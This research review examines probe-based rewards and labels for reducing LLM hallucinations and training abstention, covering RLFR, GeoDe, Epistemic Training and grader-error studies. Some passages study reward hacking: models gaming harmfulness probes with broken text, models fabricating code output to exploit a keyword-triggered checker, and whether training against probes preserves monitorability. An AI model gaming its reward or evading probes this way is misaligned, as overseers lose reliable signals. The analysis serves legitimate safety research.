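Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, produced the training labels. It checked about 5 million claims in 76,849 texts by the original Gemma and marked 65.5% as supported, 22.9% as not supported and 11.6% as lacking sufficient information. Prasad and colleagues then asked Gemma to deal with the 1.14 million unsupported claims. It tried to correct 48% of them, maintained 39% and retracted 13%, although it was better at retracting. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

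Corrections and retractions need separate probes because they succeed in different ways. Replacing "Chris Columbus" with "I'm not certain who directed it" is a good retraction but a failed correction. The correction probe sorts each attempt into five outcomes, including a fix, a missed error and a fix that introduces a new error, and the reward uses the probability of a fix. The retraction probe has three outcomes. The correction probe was trained on 489,260 graded examples and the retraction probe on 138,498.

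### How the reward works

A reward based only on the probes could favour text that scores well but reads badly, so Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma check each continuation before the probe's score counted.

| Continuation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, or mentions the checking set-up | 0 |
| Carries out a different action from the one chosen | 0 |
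| Any other correction | Correction probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Any other retraction | 0.65 × (retraction probe's score − λ), with the part in brackets kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |

A correction that fails a stricter test of how specific it is can earn at most 0.65.

Retractions are easier to learn, so a policy paid equally for both would soon do little else. The factor of 0.65 makes them worth less, and the penalty λ adjusts itself during training to hold corrections and retractions at 60:40. After each step,

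λ_new = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 60% of the continuations are retractions, λ rises by 0.04 per step. A retraction with a probe score of 0.9 earns 0.585 when λ is 0 and 0.455 when λ is 0.2, so a correction with a probe score of 0.5 is the worse choice when λ is 0 and the better one when λ is 0.2.

The published results fit this account. After 60 steps, the policy was correctly retracting about half of the unsupported claims that the probes caught and fixing fewer than 3%. By step 96, it was correctly retracting about 21% and fixing about 10%.

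The Goodfire team trained the policy for 360 steps, comparing 32 continuations per flagged claim as a group. Unlike Liang and colleagues, the team kept a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.02, and reset its reference model to the current policy every 192 steps.

The listed rewards cover only corrections and retractions. Both reward probes were trained entirely on unsupported claims, so their training data had no examples in which the right response was to leave the claim alone. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma kept 38% of the true claims that the classification probe had flagged by mistake, and afterwards it kept fewer than 0.1%. There was about one such claim per text, compared with more than five that the probes flagged correctly.

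### The 58% fall in hallucinations

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 held-out prompts and reported that it produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. At test time, the policy generated 32 continuations for each flagged claim. The system chose the most common action among them and then the continuation with the highest probe score. The figures in the table are averages over three random seeds.

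| Stage | Unsupported claims per text | Share of the original total removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, with its text left alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Claims resolved, minus true claims wrongly changed | 7.4 | 13 points |

The first 10 points of the reduction come from improvement in what the model writes by itself, so a user who ran the trained model without the probes would see only those 10 points.

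The 35 points come from the policy continuing its text after a correction or retraction instead of after the error. It then makes fewer mistakes, partly because it doesn't build on the wrong claim. Much of this effect needs no training. Prasad and colleagues report on Goodfire's website that the original Gemma got a 24.9% reduction just from having its own corrections placed in the text.

With the same probes and corrections in the text, but only one continuation per claim, the total reduction was about 31% for the untrained model and about 57% for the trained model. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for roughly 25 percentage points of the headline figure, and choosing the best of 32 continuations adds only one or two.

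Imitation had a smaller effect than reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the graded corrections and retractions they had used to fit the probes. With the probes running and corrections in the text, unsupported claims fell by 39%, but the model itself did not make fewer of them. They ran this comparison with only one seed.

They also tested whether Gemma could judge its own work. The untrained model wrote 256 continuations for each flagged claim. Selecting among them with the probes gave one that resolved the problem 34% of the time, compared with 22% when selecting by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more than before.

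### Missed claims and side effects

The two monitoring probes miss hallucinations more often than they raise false alarms. With corrections placed in the text, 85% of the claims they flagged were real hallucinations (their precision), but they caught only 56% of all hallucinations (their recall). When the text was left unchanged, precision was 88% and recall 61%. Even a perfect policy could not have corrected the hallucinations the probes missed.

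A model can reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims. The policy's own writing contained about as many claims after training as before, 63.4 per text compared with 63.6. With corrections in the text, the count fell 7% to 59.1, much less than the 45% fall in unsupported claims between the first and third rows of the table. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of texts, Gemini preferred the trained model's version in 508, so the writing quality seems to have held up.

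Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, but MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Prasad and colleagues describe the results as similar to the base model's, but the MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so if they used all of them, the drop is probably real. Of the ten benchmarks, MMLU is also the closest to a test of general factual knowledge. The original model scored only 23.3% on MATH in their set-up, compared with the 83.8% its developers reported, so the MATH result is weak evidence about any loss of ability.

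About 3% of the texts with corrections went wrong in a more obvious way. In a text about a real court case, Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States, the policy retracted the statement that the case existed, then alternated between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it.

### What the reward cost, and who graded it

Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818. A Gemini web search for each of the 32,768 continuations per step would have cost at least $344,064, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the labels that the probes needed. At the same price per search, and assuming one search per request, checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions would cost roughly $58,000. With the labels included, the web searches would cost closer to six times as much as the probes, though the same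 probes could be used in further training runs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools as for the training labels. If it wrongly treats certain true claims as unsupported, the probes learn the mistake, the policy learns to withdraw those claims, and the evaluation counts this as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand with their own web searches, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. The 58% reduction is therefore in hallucinations as Gemini judges them. A different grader, or human fact checkers, would have given stronger evidence.

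### Probes on a frozen copy

During RLFR training, the policy writes the text, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes it, and the probes read the copy's hidden states rather than the policy's. Training changes only the policy's weights, and no gradient (the signal that determines how each weight should change) passes through the probes. The policy can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

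This precaution matters because a model may learn to satisfy a probe rather than the goal behind it. Earlier work cited in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that whether this happens depends on the quality of the probe and on regularisation.

Keeping a frozen copy of the original model would double the memory needed when the trained model is in use, so Prasad and colleagues tested whether they could drop it after training. They used the reward probes to choose among 32 continuations, running the probes on hidden states from either the original model or the trained one.

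| Hidden states used | Claims fixed | Claims correctly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Trained model | 22.9% | 32.4% |

The results were practically identical. The monitoring probes also kept working, catching 62% of unsupported claims in the original model's texts and 61% in the trained model's. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one model and 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation could change them.

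*Drop the Act* (2026) uses the same arrangement for a different goal, which is to stop the model from writing more reasoning steps once it can already give the right answer. A frozen base model and a frozen probe score the policy's text. Depending on the score, the policy either keeps the reward it earned for a correct answer or gets zero.

### Probes on the model in training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses "frozen" differently, to describe a probe whose own weights stay fixed. Its probes always read the model being trained, and gradients pass through them. The paper compares frozen probes with probes refitted to the model's current hidden states after every update.

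They first tried to make two models comply less with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and the other was Mistral 7B, which never had any. With fixed probes, training drove the probe's penalty to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability stayed close to its original level. In a second experiment, on honesty under pressure, refitted probes raised Qwen3 14B's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

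The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models to test whether monitoring still worked. The AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models, and for dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Training on the probes had not made either property harder to detect, at least for a probe fitted afterwards to the same kind of data.

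The models learned some odd ways of being harmless. They almost never refused outright, and often produced broken text or treated the request as innocent. One gave a recipe for chicken fajitas when asked how to make a bomb. The probe penalised harmful content but did not define a good reply. For a similar reason, RLFR checks that text is readable and specific. In the honesty experiment, the replies stayed coherent.

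Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used another method that avoids backpropagating through the probe. A probe picked the least and most toxic of five replies by Gemma 3 1B, and they then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs. The probe they had trained against still had an AUROC of 0.977, and new probes reached 0.926, compared with 0.770 after training with the classifier. They ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 14% and 11% could be due to chance.

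### Rewards for answering or abstaining

RLFR rewards a model for repairing claims it has already made. Searches of arXiv found no work from 2025 or 2026 that uses a hidden-state probe's score directly as the reward for answering or abstaining. The large AI companies may have tried this, in published work or internally.

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, came close. They trained three copies of a model to plan a query, select evidence and write an answer, all for the same reward:

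R = α · (overlap with the reference answer) − λ · H

A small frozen classifier computes H, a hallucination risk between 0 and 1, from the sizes of the model's attention outputs. The classifier was trained once on TruthfulQA. Across three models, the share of answers with claims that the evidence didn't support was 3.3 to 10.7 percentage points lower than for the best competing system. The method still needs a reference answer for each question, and the reward has no term for abstaining.

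Most methods that reward abstention take the reward from an answer key. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong number, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's accuracy is above λ/(1 + λ). The model started at 70% accuracy on the problems it answered, and λ was set to put the threshold at 75%. After training, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy had risen past 75% within 40 steps and answering had become the better choice.

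This could not happen with a question-level probe on a frozen copy. The probe reads only the question, so the reward for answering each question is fixed before training begins. If the policy learned to solve a problem that the original model got wrong, the reward would still favour "I don't know". That matters little for facts the model never learned. For reasoning problems, researchers would need to refit the probe as the model improves, or use an answer-level probe that can detect the new solution.

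## Probe labels compared with answer-key labels

None of the reinforcement learning experiments so far has changed only the source of the labels. The comparison by Xue and colleagues came closest, but it also changed what the reward model evaluated.

Supervised fine-tuning allows a cleaner test. Researchers write a target reply y for each training question q, and training makes that exact reply more likely by lowering

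L = −Σ_t log π(y_t | q, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where y_t is the target's token number t. Two runs can then share the same model, question source and settings and differ only in the rule that decides which questions get "I don't know" as their target. No reward model adds errors of its own, and the policy doesn't have to stumble on an abstention before it can learn one.

### R-Tuning, the answer-key baseline

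The usual baseline comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which asks the model each training question once and compares its answer with the key. The main version keeps the correct answer in the target for every question and adds "I am sure" if the model got it right or "I am unsure" if it didn't. A simpler version, used in later comparisons with probes, replaces the answer with "I don't know" on the questions the model got wrong.

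Zhang and colleagues also labeled questions as sure or unsure without an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. They scored the trained models by how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. Models trained on the sampling labels scored higher than those trained on answer-key labels in 8 of 12 comparisons, including all six on one dataset but only two of six on MMLU. Answer-key labels therefore had no clear advantage over labels from the model's own answers in this comparison, which did not use a probe.

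### GeoDe and distance from the dividing plane

GeoDe (geometric denoising) is the method, described earlier, that An and colleagues use to filter out borderline questions. Their probe reads the final layer's hidden state at the last token of either the question or the model's answer. They fit the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, use it to label the other 77,600 or so training questions, and fine-tune the model on the quarter farthest from the dividing plane, about 19,400. For questions labelled known, the target is the reference answer.

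The distance |w · h + b| / ‖w‖ reflects the probe's confidence. Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so ‖w‖ = 5. A question with h = (2, 1) gives w · h + b = 5 and a distance of 1, while a question with h = (1, 0.75) gives 1 and a distance of 0.2. The probe labels both as known, with probability 0.99 for the first and 0.73 for the second. Because ‖w‖ is the same for every question, sorting by distance gives the same order as sorting by how far the probability is from 0.5, so the distance adds no information beyond the probability.

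The method still needs an answer key to fit the probe and to supply the targets for known questions. The probe replaces the key only for classifying questions as known or unknown.

An and colleagues compare GeoDe with R-Tuning and with Probe-Tuning, which labels questions with a probe but doesn't filter them. Comparing R-Tuning with Probe-Tuning tests the effect of the label source, and comparing Probe-Tuning with GeoDe tests the effect of the filter.

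### Scores on TriviaQA

The main measure is a reliability score that differs from the one Xu and colleagues use. A test question counts as known if the original model answers it correctly after seeing a few example questions and answers. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, each of which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The answering score rewards correct answers to known questions, and the abstention score rewards "I don't know" on unknown ones.

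In an example with 100 questions, 60 are known and 40 are unknown. After training, the model answers 45 of the known questions correctly and 3 wrongly, and abstains on 12. It answers 12 of the unknown questions wrongly and abstains on 28. The answering score is 75 because the 45 correct answers are 75% of both the 60 known questions and the 60 answers given. The abstention score is 70 because the 28 correct abstentions are 70% of both the 40 unknown questions and the 40 abstentions. Reliability is then about 72.4.

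| Method | Llama 3 8B: answering / abstention / reliability | Qwen3 8B: answering / abstention / reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that invites abstention, no training | 78.7 / 35.3 / 48.8 | 74.0 / 55.1 / 63.2 |
| R-Tuning (answer key) | 77.3 / 71.6 / 74.4 | 75.8 / 74.3 / 75.0 |
| Probe-Tuning, last question token | 78.8 / 72.8 / 75.7 | 75.0 / 71.7 / 73.3 |
| Probe-Tuning, last answer token | 75.8 / 71.3 / 73.4 | 75.4 / 72.8 / 74.1 |
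| GeoDe, last question token | 80.9 / 73.7 / 77.1 | 77.7 / 77.4 / 77.6 |
| GeoDe, last answer token | 79.8 / 73.7 / 76.7 | 75.6 / 75.6 / 75.6 |

With the question token, plain probe labels scored 1.3 points higher than answer-key labels on Llama and 1.7 points lower on Qwen. With the answer token, they scored lower on both models. These are averages over three random seeds with no error bars, so differences of this size show at most that the two sources of labels are about equally good. The test also slightly favors the answer key, because it classifies questions as known in much the same way as R-Tuning labels its training data.

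GeoDe beat R-Tuning in all four cases, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. To find out how much of this gain came from the filter, An and colleagues also filtered the answer-key labels on Qwen3 8B. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, a rule similar to the one Liang and colleagues used to label their probe's training data.

| Source of labels (Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA) | Unfiltered | Clear cases only |
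|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| Probe, last question token | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Probe, last answer token | 74.1 | 75.6 |

Filtering improved the score in every row. With filtered data, the answer-key labels score between the two probes, and on Natural Questions they trail one probe by 1.6 points and tie with the other. Most of GeoDe's lead over ordinary R-Tuning therefore seems to come from dropping doubtful questions. The probe does take less compute, since it needs one pass through the model for each question instead of ten sampled answers.

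### Near the plane and far from it

An and colleagues divided the training questions into ten equal-sized groups by distance. The probe's accuracy rose with distance, and its AUROC in the nearest group was below 0.6. They then trained Qwen3 8B on questions at different distances.

| Questions used for training | TriviaQA: question token / answer token | Natural Questions: question token / answer token |
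|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 / 75.6 | 61.6 / 60.0 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 / 74.1 | 58.4 / 58.1 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 / 70.5 | 58.0 / 56.6 |

The order is the same in all four columns, which is good evidence that distance measures label quality. But even training on the nearest quarter, where many labels were little better than guesses, gave 73.2, almost the same as unfiltered Probe-Tuning and ten points above prompting alone. This may be because these labels all come from a single probe. They are often wrong about the model's knowledge, but they follow one consistent rule, which a model can learn from borderline questions and apply to clear ones.

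Reliability on TriviaQA also depended on the size of the selection. It was 68.1 with the farthest 6.25% of questions, 73.4 with 12.5%, 77.6 with 25%, 75.6 with 50% and 75.4 with 75%. An and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the small selections to too little data, and those of the large selections to the return of borderline questions. They measured this on the same test sets as the main results, so if they used these scores to choose 25%, GeoDe's lead is slightly overstated.

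The filter can also change the mix of targets. In a separate experiment with 20,000 training examples, An and colleagues found that training on a larger share of known questions led to both more correct answers and more hallucinations. GeoDe's rule doesn't hold that share constant, but it improved both the answering and abstention scores on TriviaQA, which a change in the mix alone would be unlikely to do.

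### Results on other questions

All the training questions came from TriviaQA. An and colleagues tested the same models on Natural Questions, on science exam questions (SciQ), and on SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. The table gives reliability.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: Natural Questions / SciQ / SimpleQA | Qwen3 8B: Natural Questions / SciQ / SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
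| Prompt only | 58.7 / 10.4 / 23.8 | 59.8 / 57.6 / 19.5 |
| R-Tuning | 58.7 / 63.5 / 25.4 | 58.7 / 59.3 / 21.0 |
| Probe-Tuning, question token | 62.5 / 64.5 / 22.6 | 59.4 / 58.5 / 21.0 |
| GeoDe, question token | 64.0 / 68.3 / 30.7 | 61.6 / 59.8 / 21.7 |
| GeoDe, answer token | 63.3 / 69.3 / 31.2 | 60.0 / 61.6 / 22.8 |

GeoDe with the question token beat R-Tuning by about five points on each dataset for Llama, but by less than one point on two of the three for Qwen. On Natural Questions, asking the untrained model to abstain when unsure did as well as R-Tuning on Llama and better on Qwen. In both models, the question token worked better on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the answer token worked better on the other two.

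Results were similar for smaller models. GeoDe raised the TriviaQA score from 74.6 to 76.9 for Qwen3 4B and from 68.7 to 69.5 for Qwen3 1.7B, though the smallest model lost 0.3 points on Natural Questions.

A reading test shows what the reliability score can hide. Each question included a passage containing the answer, so errors came from misreading the passage rather than from lacking a fact.

| Method | Correct / abstained / wrong (%) | Precision | Reliability |
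|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2 / 0 / 28.8 | 71% | |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 / 27.2 / 11.8 | 84% | 63.7 |
| Probe-Tuning, question token | 67.3 / 19.7 / 13.0 | 84% | 61.0 |
| GeoDe, question token | 51.5 / 39.3 / 9.2 | 85% | 61.8 |
| GeoDe, answer token | 55.8 / 35.0 / 9.2 | 86% | 69.3 |

Probe-Tuning has the lowest reliability in the table but arguably the best results for a user. Per hundred questions, it produced 3.9 fewer correct answers and 15.8 fewer errors, while GeoDe with the same token produced 19.7 fewer correct answers and 19.6 fewer errors. An and colleagues describe over-abstention as an open problem.

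### The model's own word probabilities

A probe isn't the only substitute for a key. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used the average log-probability that a model gives the tokens of its own answer:

s(q) = (1/m) · Σ_i log p(t_i | q, t_1 … t_(i−1))

Here t_1 to t_m are the answer's tokens. The training target was "I'm not sure" for questions with low scores and the model's own answer for the others, so the method used no reference answers. Asaria and colleagues compared it with the same training on answer-key labels, using six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They set both methods to answer about the same share of questions.

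Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two kinds of labels on any model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 14.9% with answer-key labels and to 16.4% with labels from the model's own probabilities. For Qwen3 8B, it fell from 57.9% to 20.8% and 17.9%, respectively. The models had become very cautious, though, and with labels from their own probabilities, Llama answered only 38% of the questions and Qwen 19%. Each version was trained once and tested on 700 questions, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

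GeoDe's experiments don't include fine-tuning with labels of this kind, so it isn't known whether a probe would do better. A probe is most likely to help with errors that a model makes confidently. Asaria and colleagues name these errors as their method's main weakness and suggest probes as a remedy. In tests by Tan and colleagues, probes kept much of their accuracy on errors that a model repeats every time.

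Even correct labels may not be enough to prevent some of these errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on real knowledge of the subject, such as mistaking the city where a politician made their career for their birthplace, from errors with no such basis. A model trained to refuse 1,000 questions with baseless errors refused only 28% of the questions where it misused real knowledge. Training directly on 1,000 questions of that second type raised the figure only to 33%. The paper attributes this to the hidden states for these questions, which vary too much for the model to learn one rule for refusing them.

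### Epistemic Training on long texts

The choice of labels matters more for long texts, which have no answer key. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) had Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B write about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. They call their method Epistemic Training.

1. The model writes ten texts on each subject, and another model splits them into single claims.
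2. A linear probe reads the hidden state at each claim's last token, from a middle layer, and predicts whether the claim is true.
3. The researchers delete the claims that the probe rejects, and a third model merges the rest into a paragraph. If no claim survives, the target becomes a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" followed by the name.
4. They fine-tune the original model on these paragraphs.

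For comparison, Newman and colleagues replaced the probe with MiniCheck, a small model that checks each claim against the subject's Wikipedia page. They also trained on Wikipedia text itself. The probe tends to reject more claims than MiniCheck, and shorter texts can be more accurate just because they are shorter. They therefore kept the same number of claims per subject under every condition, taking those with the highest probe or checker scores. The table gives the results for Mistral on biographies of 932 people who weren't in the training data.

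| Training text | Claims kept by | Claims supported | Claims per text | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | No filter | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own | Random choice | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own | Checker | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own | Probe (Epistemic Training) | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

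The probe beat the checker by 7.1 points with almost the same abstention rate, so its lead didn't come from refusing more often. It was ahead in all nine combinations of three models and three subjects, by 0.1 to 7.9 points. Random choice alone produced about half of the improvement over the original model, presumably by making the texts shorter and teaching the model to refuse.

The probe's better result is surprising because its training texts were less accurate. Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims the probe kept for Mistral's biographies, compared with 100% by definition for the checker's texts. Newman and colleagues think that training on facts a model barely knows encourages it to state more such facts, and that the probe removes these facts from the training texts. The Wikipedia rows fit this explanation, since all the claims there were assumed to be true and dropping some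 of them still raised the result by 12 points.

The probe also prefers vague claims. For example, only the probe accepted the claim "He was taught the classics" about George Washington, while only the checker accepted one that named his birthplace. Vague statements are easier to support, and the trained model learned to write them. Two annotators rated 100 of its biographies for detail from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95. One that scored 0 read "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." By a rough estimate from the table, the original model wrote about 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per biography, while the trained model wrote about 8 supported and 2 to 3 unsupported.

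MiniCheck both labelled the probe's training data and scored the final results, as Gemini did for RLFR, so the rise from 29.6% to 76.6% may be partly an artefact. MiniCheck agreed with human labels on 83% of about 3,000 claims. Its mistakes are a less likely explanation for the probe's lead over the checker, because the checker's condition used MiniCheck directly and should have benefited from those mistakes at least as much.

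The method also failed outright for Llama 2 7B, where the probe rejected every Wikipedia claim about people, leaving nothing to train on. Learning to abstain on one subject carried over poorly to others. Mistral trained on biographies refused 29.3% of requests for biographies but only 2.5% of those for plots and none of those for medical terms, although its claims about plots and medical terms became more accurate. On TriviaQA, where each answer is a single claim, the checker led the probe by 1.9 points for Mistral and 1.0 for Llama 2, which is within the variation between runs. GeoDe's unfiltered comparison on the same dataset gave a similar result.

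### Known claims without a probe

The benefit of training on familiar facts doesn't depend on reading hidden states. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3 4B knew a claim by asking it five differently worded questions and collecting two answers to each. They counted the claim as known if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. Then they removed the unknown claims from the reply and trained the model on what was left.

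On 500 biography requests, the share of supported claims was 56.2% when the recall test chose the claims, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.3% when an external check chose them. The model trained with the recall test also refused 252 of the requests, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 6 with the external check. The recall test was applied to reference texts and the external check to the model's own texts, so the two methods differ in both how claims were chosen and which texts they came from.

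In another, better-controlled experiment, they kept the prompts, the settings and the number of refusals among the training examples (302) fixed, and changed only which factual claims stayed in the texts.

| Known share of the factual claims in training | Claims supported | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Trained on the same 302 refusals, the model refused far more often when the rest of its training data contained only facts it knew. The texts with no known claims were somewhat shorter, which Becker and colleagues couldn't avoid. The result supports Newman and colleagues' explanation and suggests that the benefit came from labelling claims by the model's own knowledge. A probe does this with little compute, but repeated questioning can do it too.

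### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Probe labels work about as well as answer-key labels on short questions, and probes filter long texts better than an external checker does. These results are encouraging for probe-based feedback mainly where no answer key exists. They come from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

The advantage from filtering carries over only in part. A designer could use a question-level probe to drop borderline questions before reinforcement learning begins, as GeoDe does. An answer-level probe used as a reward, however, must score whatever the policy writes, including replies near the probe's dividing plane. A designer could give those replies a neutral reward, but the policy would then learn little from them.

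GeoDe also uses only which side of the plane a question falls on and how questions rank by distance from it, so its results don't test the calibration a probe needs when its score is the reward. Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on reference answers can train the model on the right answer even if the model would never have produced it.

A bad probe also does less harm in fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the researchers compute the labels once, on a fixed set of questions or claims, and a mistaken label affects one target. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new replies, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more common, even when the probe has overrated them.

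## How probe errors reach the trained model

When a probe's score is wrong, training rewards the wrong replies, and what the policy learns from them may carry over to questions the probe never scored. The damage depends partly on the reward values, which determine how sure the policy must be before answering has a higher expected reward than not answering.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns r and a wrong answer costs c. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than r when

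p > (r + c) / (1 + c)

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 67% |
| 0 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 85% |

The second and third rows are the same rule on different scales, since doubling the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 and then subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1.

### A policy that follows its probe exactly

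A hypothetical model is always right when it answers a known question and always wrong when it answers an unknown one. A question-level probe correctly classifies 85% of the known questions and 85% of the unknown ones, and training has taught the model to answer exactly when the probe classifies a question as known. The table shows the results on 1,000 questions.

| Known questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Needless abstentions | Share of answers that are wrong |
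|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 170 | 120 | 710 | 30 | 41% |
| 600 | 510 | 60 | 430 | 90 | 11% |
| 900 | 765 | 15 | 220 | 135 | 2% |

With 600 known questions, the model would make 400 errors without the probe. With the probe, it makes 60 errors but also withholds 90 right answers. With 200 known questions, 120 of its 290 answers are wrong, although the probe is just as accurate, because most of the questions are unknown and the probe misses 15% of those. With 900 known questions, more than half of the abstentions are on questions the model knows.

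Now let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. If the model knows a share k of the questions and the probe is right on a share a of both kinds, then the average reward per question is

- (k + a) / 2 for following the probe,
- k for always answering,
- 1/2 for always abstaining.

Always answering therefore earns more reward than following the probe once k exceeds a, which here means once the model knows more than 85% of the questions. With 900 known questions, following the probe earns 0.875 per question and always answering earns 0.9. Above 85%, most of the questions that the probe classifies as unknown are known, so abstaining on them loses reward. By the same reasoning, always abstaining is better than following the probe when the model knows less than 15% of the questions. If Liang's probes do no better than chance on the unlabelled questions, their estimated accuracy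 is 75%, as given earlier, and they would be worth following only when k is between 25% and 75%.

Moving the cut-off can avoid this loss. A probe fitted to equal numbers of known and unknown questions gives probabilities that are correct for that mix. If 90% of the questions in use are known, the odds that a question is known are nine times what the probe's score implies. A score of 0.3 then corresponds to a probability of about 79%, and the model should answer. The designer needs a labelled sample of the questions in use to estimate k.

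### Random and systematic errors

Training may not reproduce the probe's verdicts exactly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, defines an error as random if it doesn't depend on the question or the reply, apart from whether the reply is correct. An error is systematic if it depends on some property, such as the reply's format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones, which could average out during training.

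Suppose a grader pays 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, accepts a wrong answer with probability e_w and rejects a right one with probability e_r. An answer with a chance p of being right earns e_w + p(1 − e_w − e_r) on average. If both error rates are 15%, right answers earn 0.85 and wrong ones 0.15, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7 and learning slows. When abstaining earns r, answering pays if

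p > (r − e_w) / (1 − e_w − e_r)

With r = 0.5, this threshold stays at one half if the two error rates are equal. It falls if the grader mostly errs by accepting wrong answers and rises if the grader mostly errs by rejecting right ones. Random errors can therefore change how often a policy answers.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in training. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 3 7B to add several decimal numbers, with no option to abstain. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time.

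| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reverses a fixed share of verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

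A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so the model had nothing left to learn from. The "python" rule did more damage because the models began to write code they couldn't run and made up its output. The checker's error rate before training did not predict the outcome. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, caused only a stall.

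A probe's accuracy on a test set, such as the 85% that Liang and colleagues report, also gives its error rate before training. These errors are not strictly random, since a probe on a frozen copy of the model always gives the same text the same score. But errors that are fixed for each question may still follow no pattern that a policy could apply to other questions. Finding out whether such errors spread requires a different experiment.

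### Errors tied to single questions

Yue and Vance (2026) ran that experiment in November 2026 and reported it in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 GRPO runs, they trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". As in the worked example, an answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, and an abstention earned 0.5. Each run had 120 steps and used 750 training questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions or PopQA, which asks about named people, places and works. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the original model. Yue and Vance then tested each policy on about 750 other questions from the same source.

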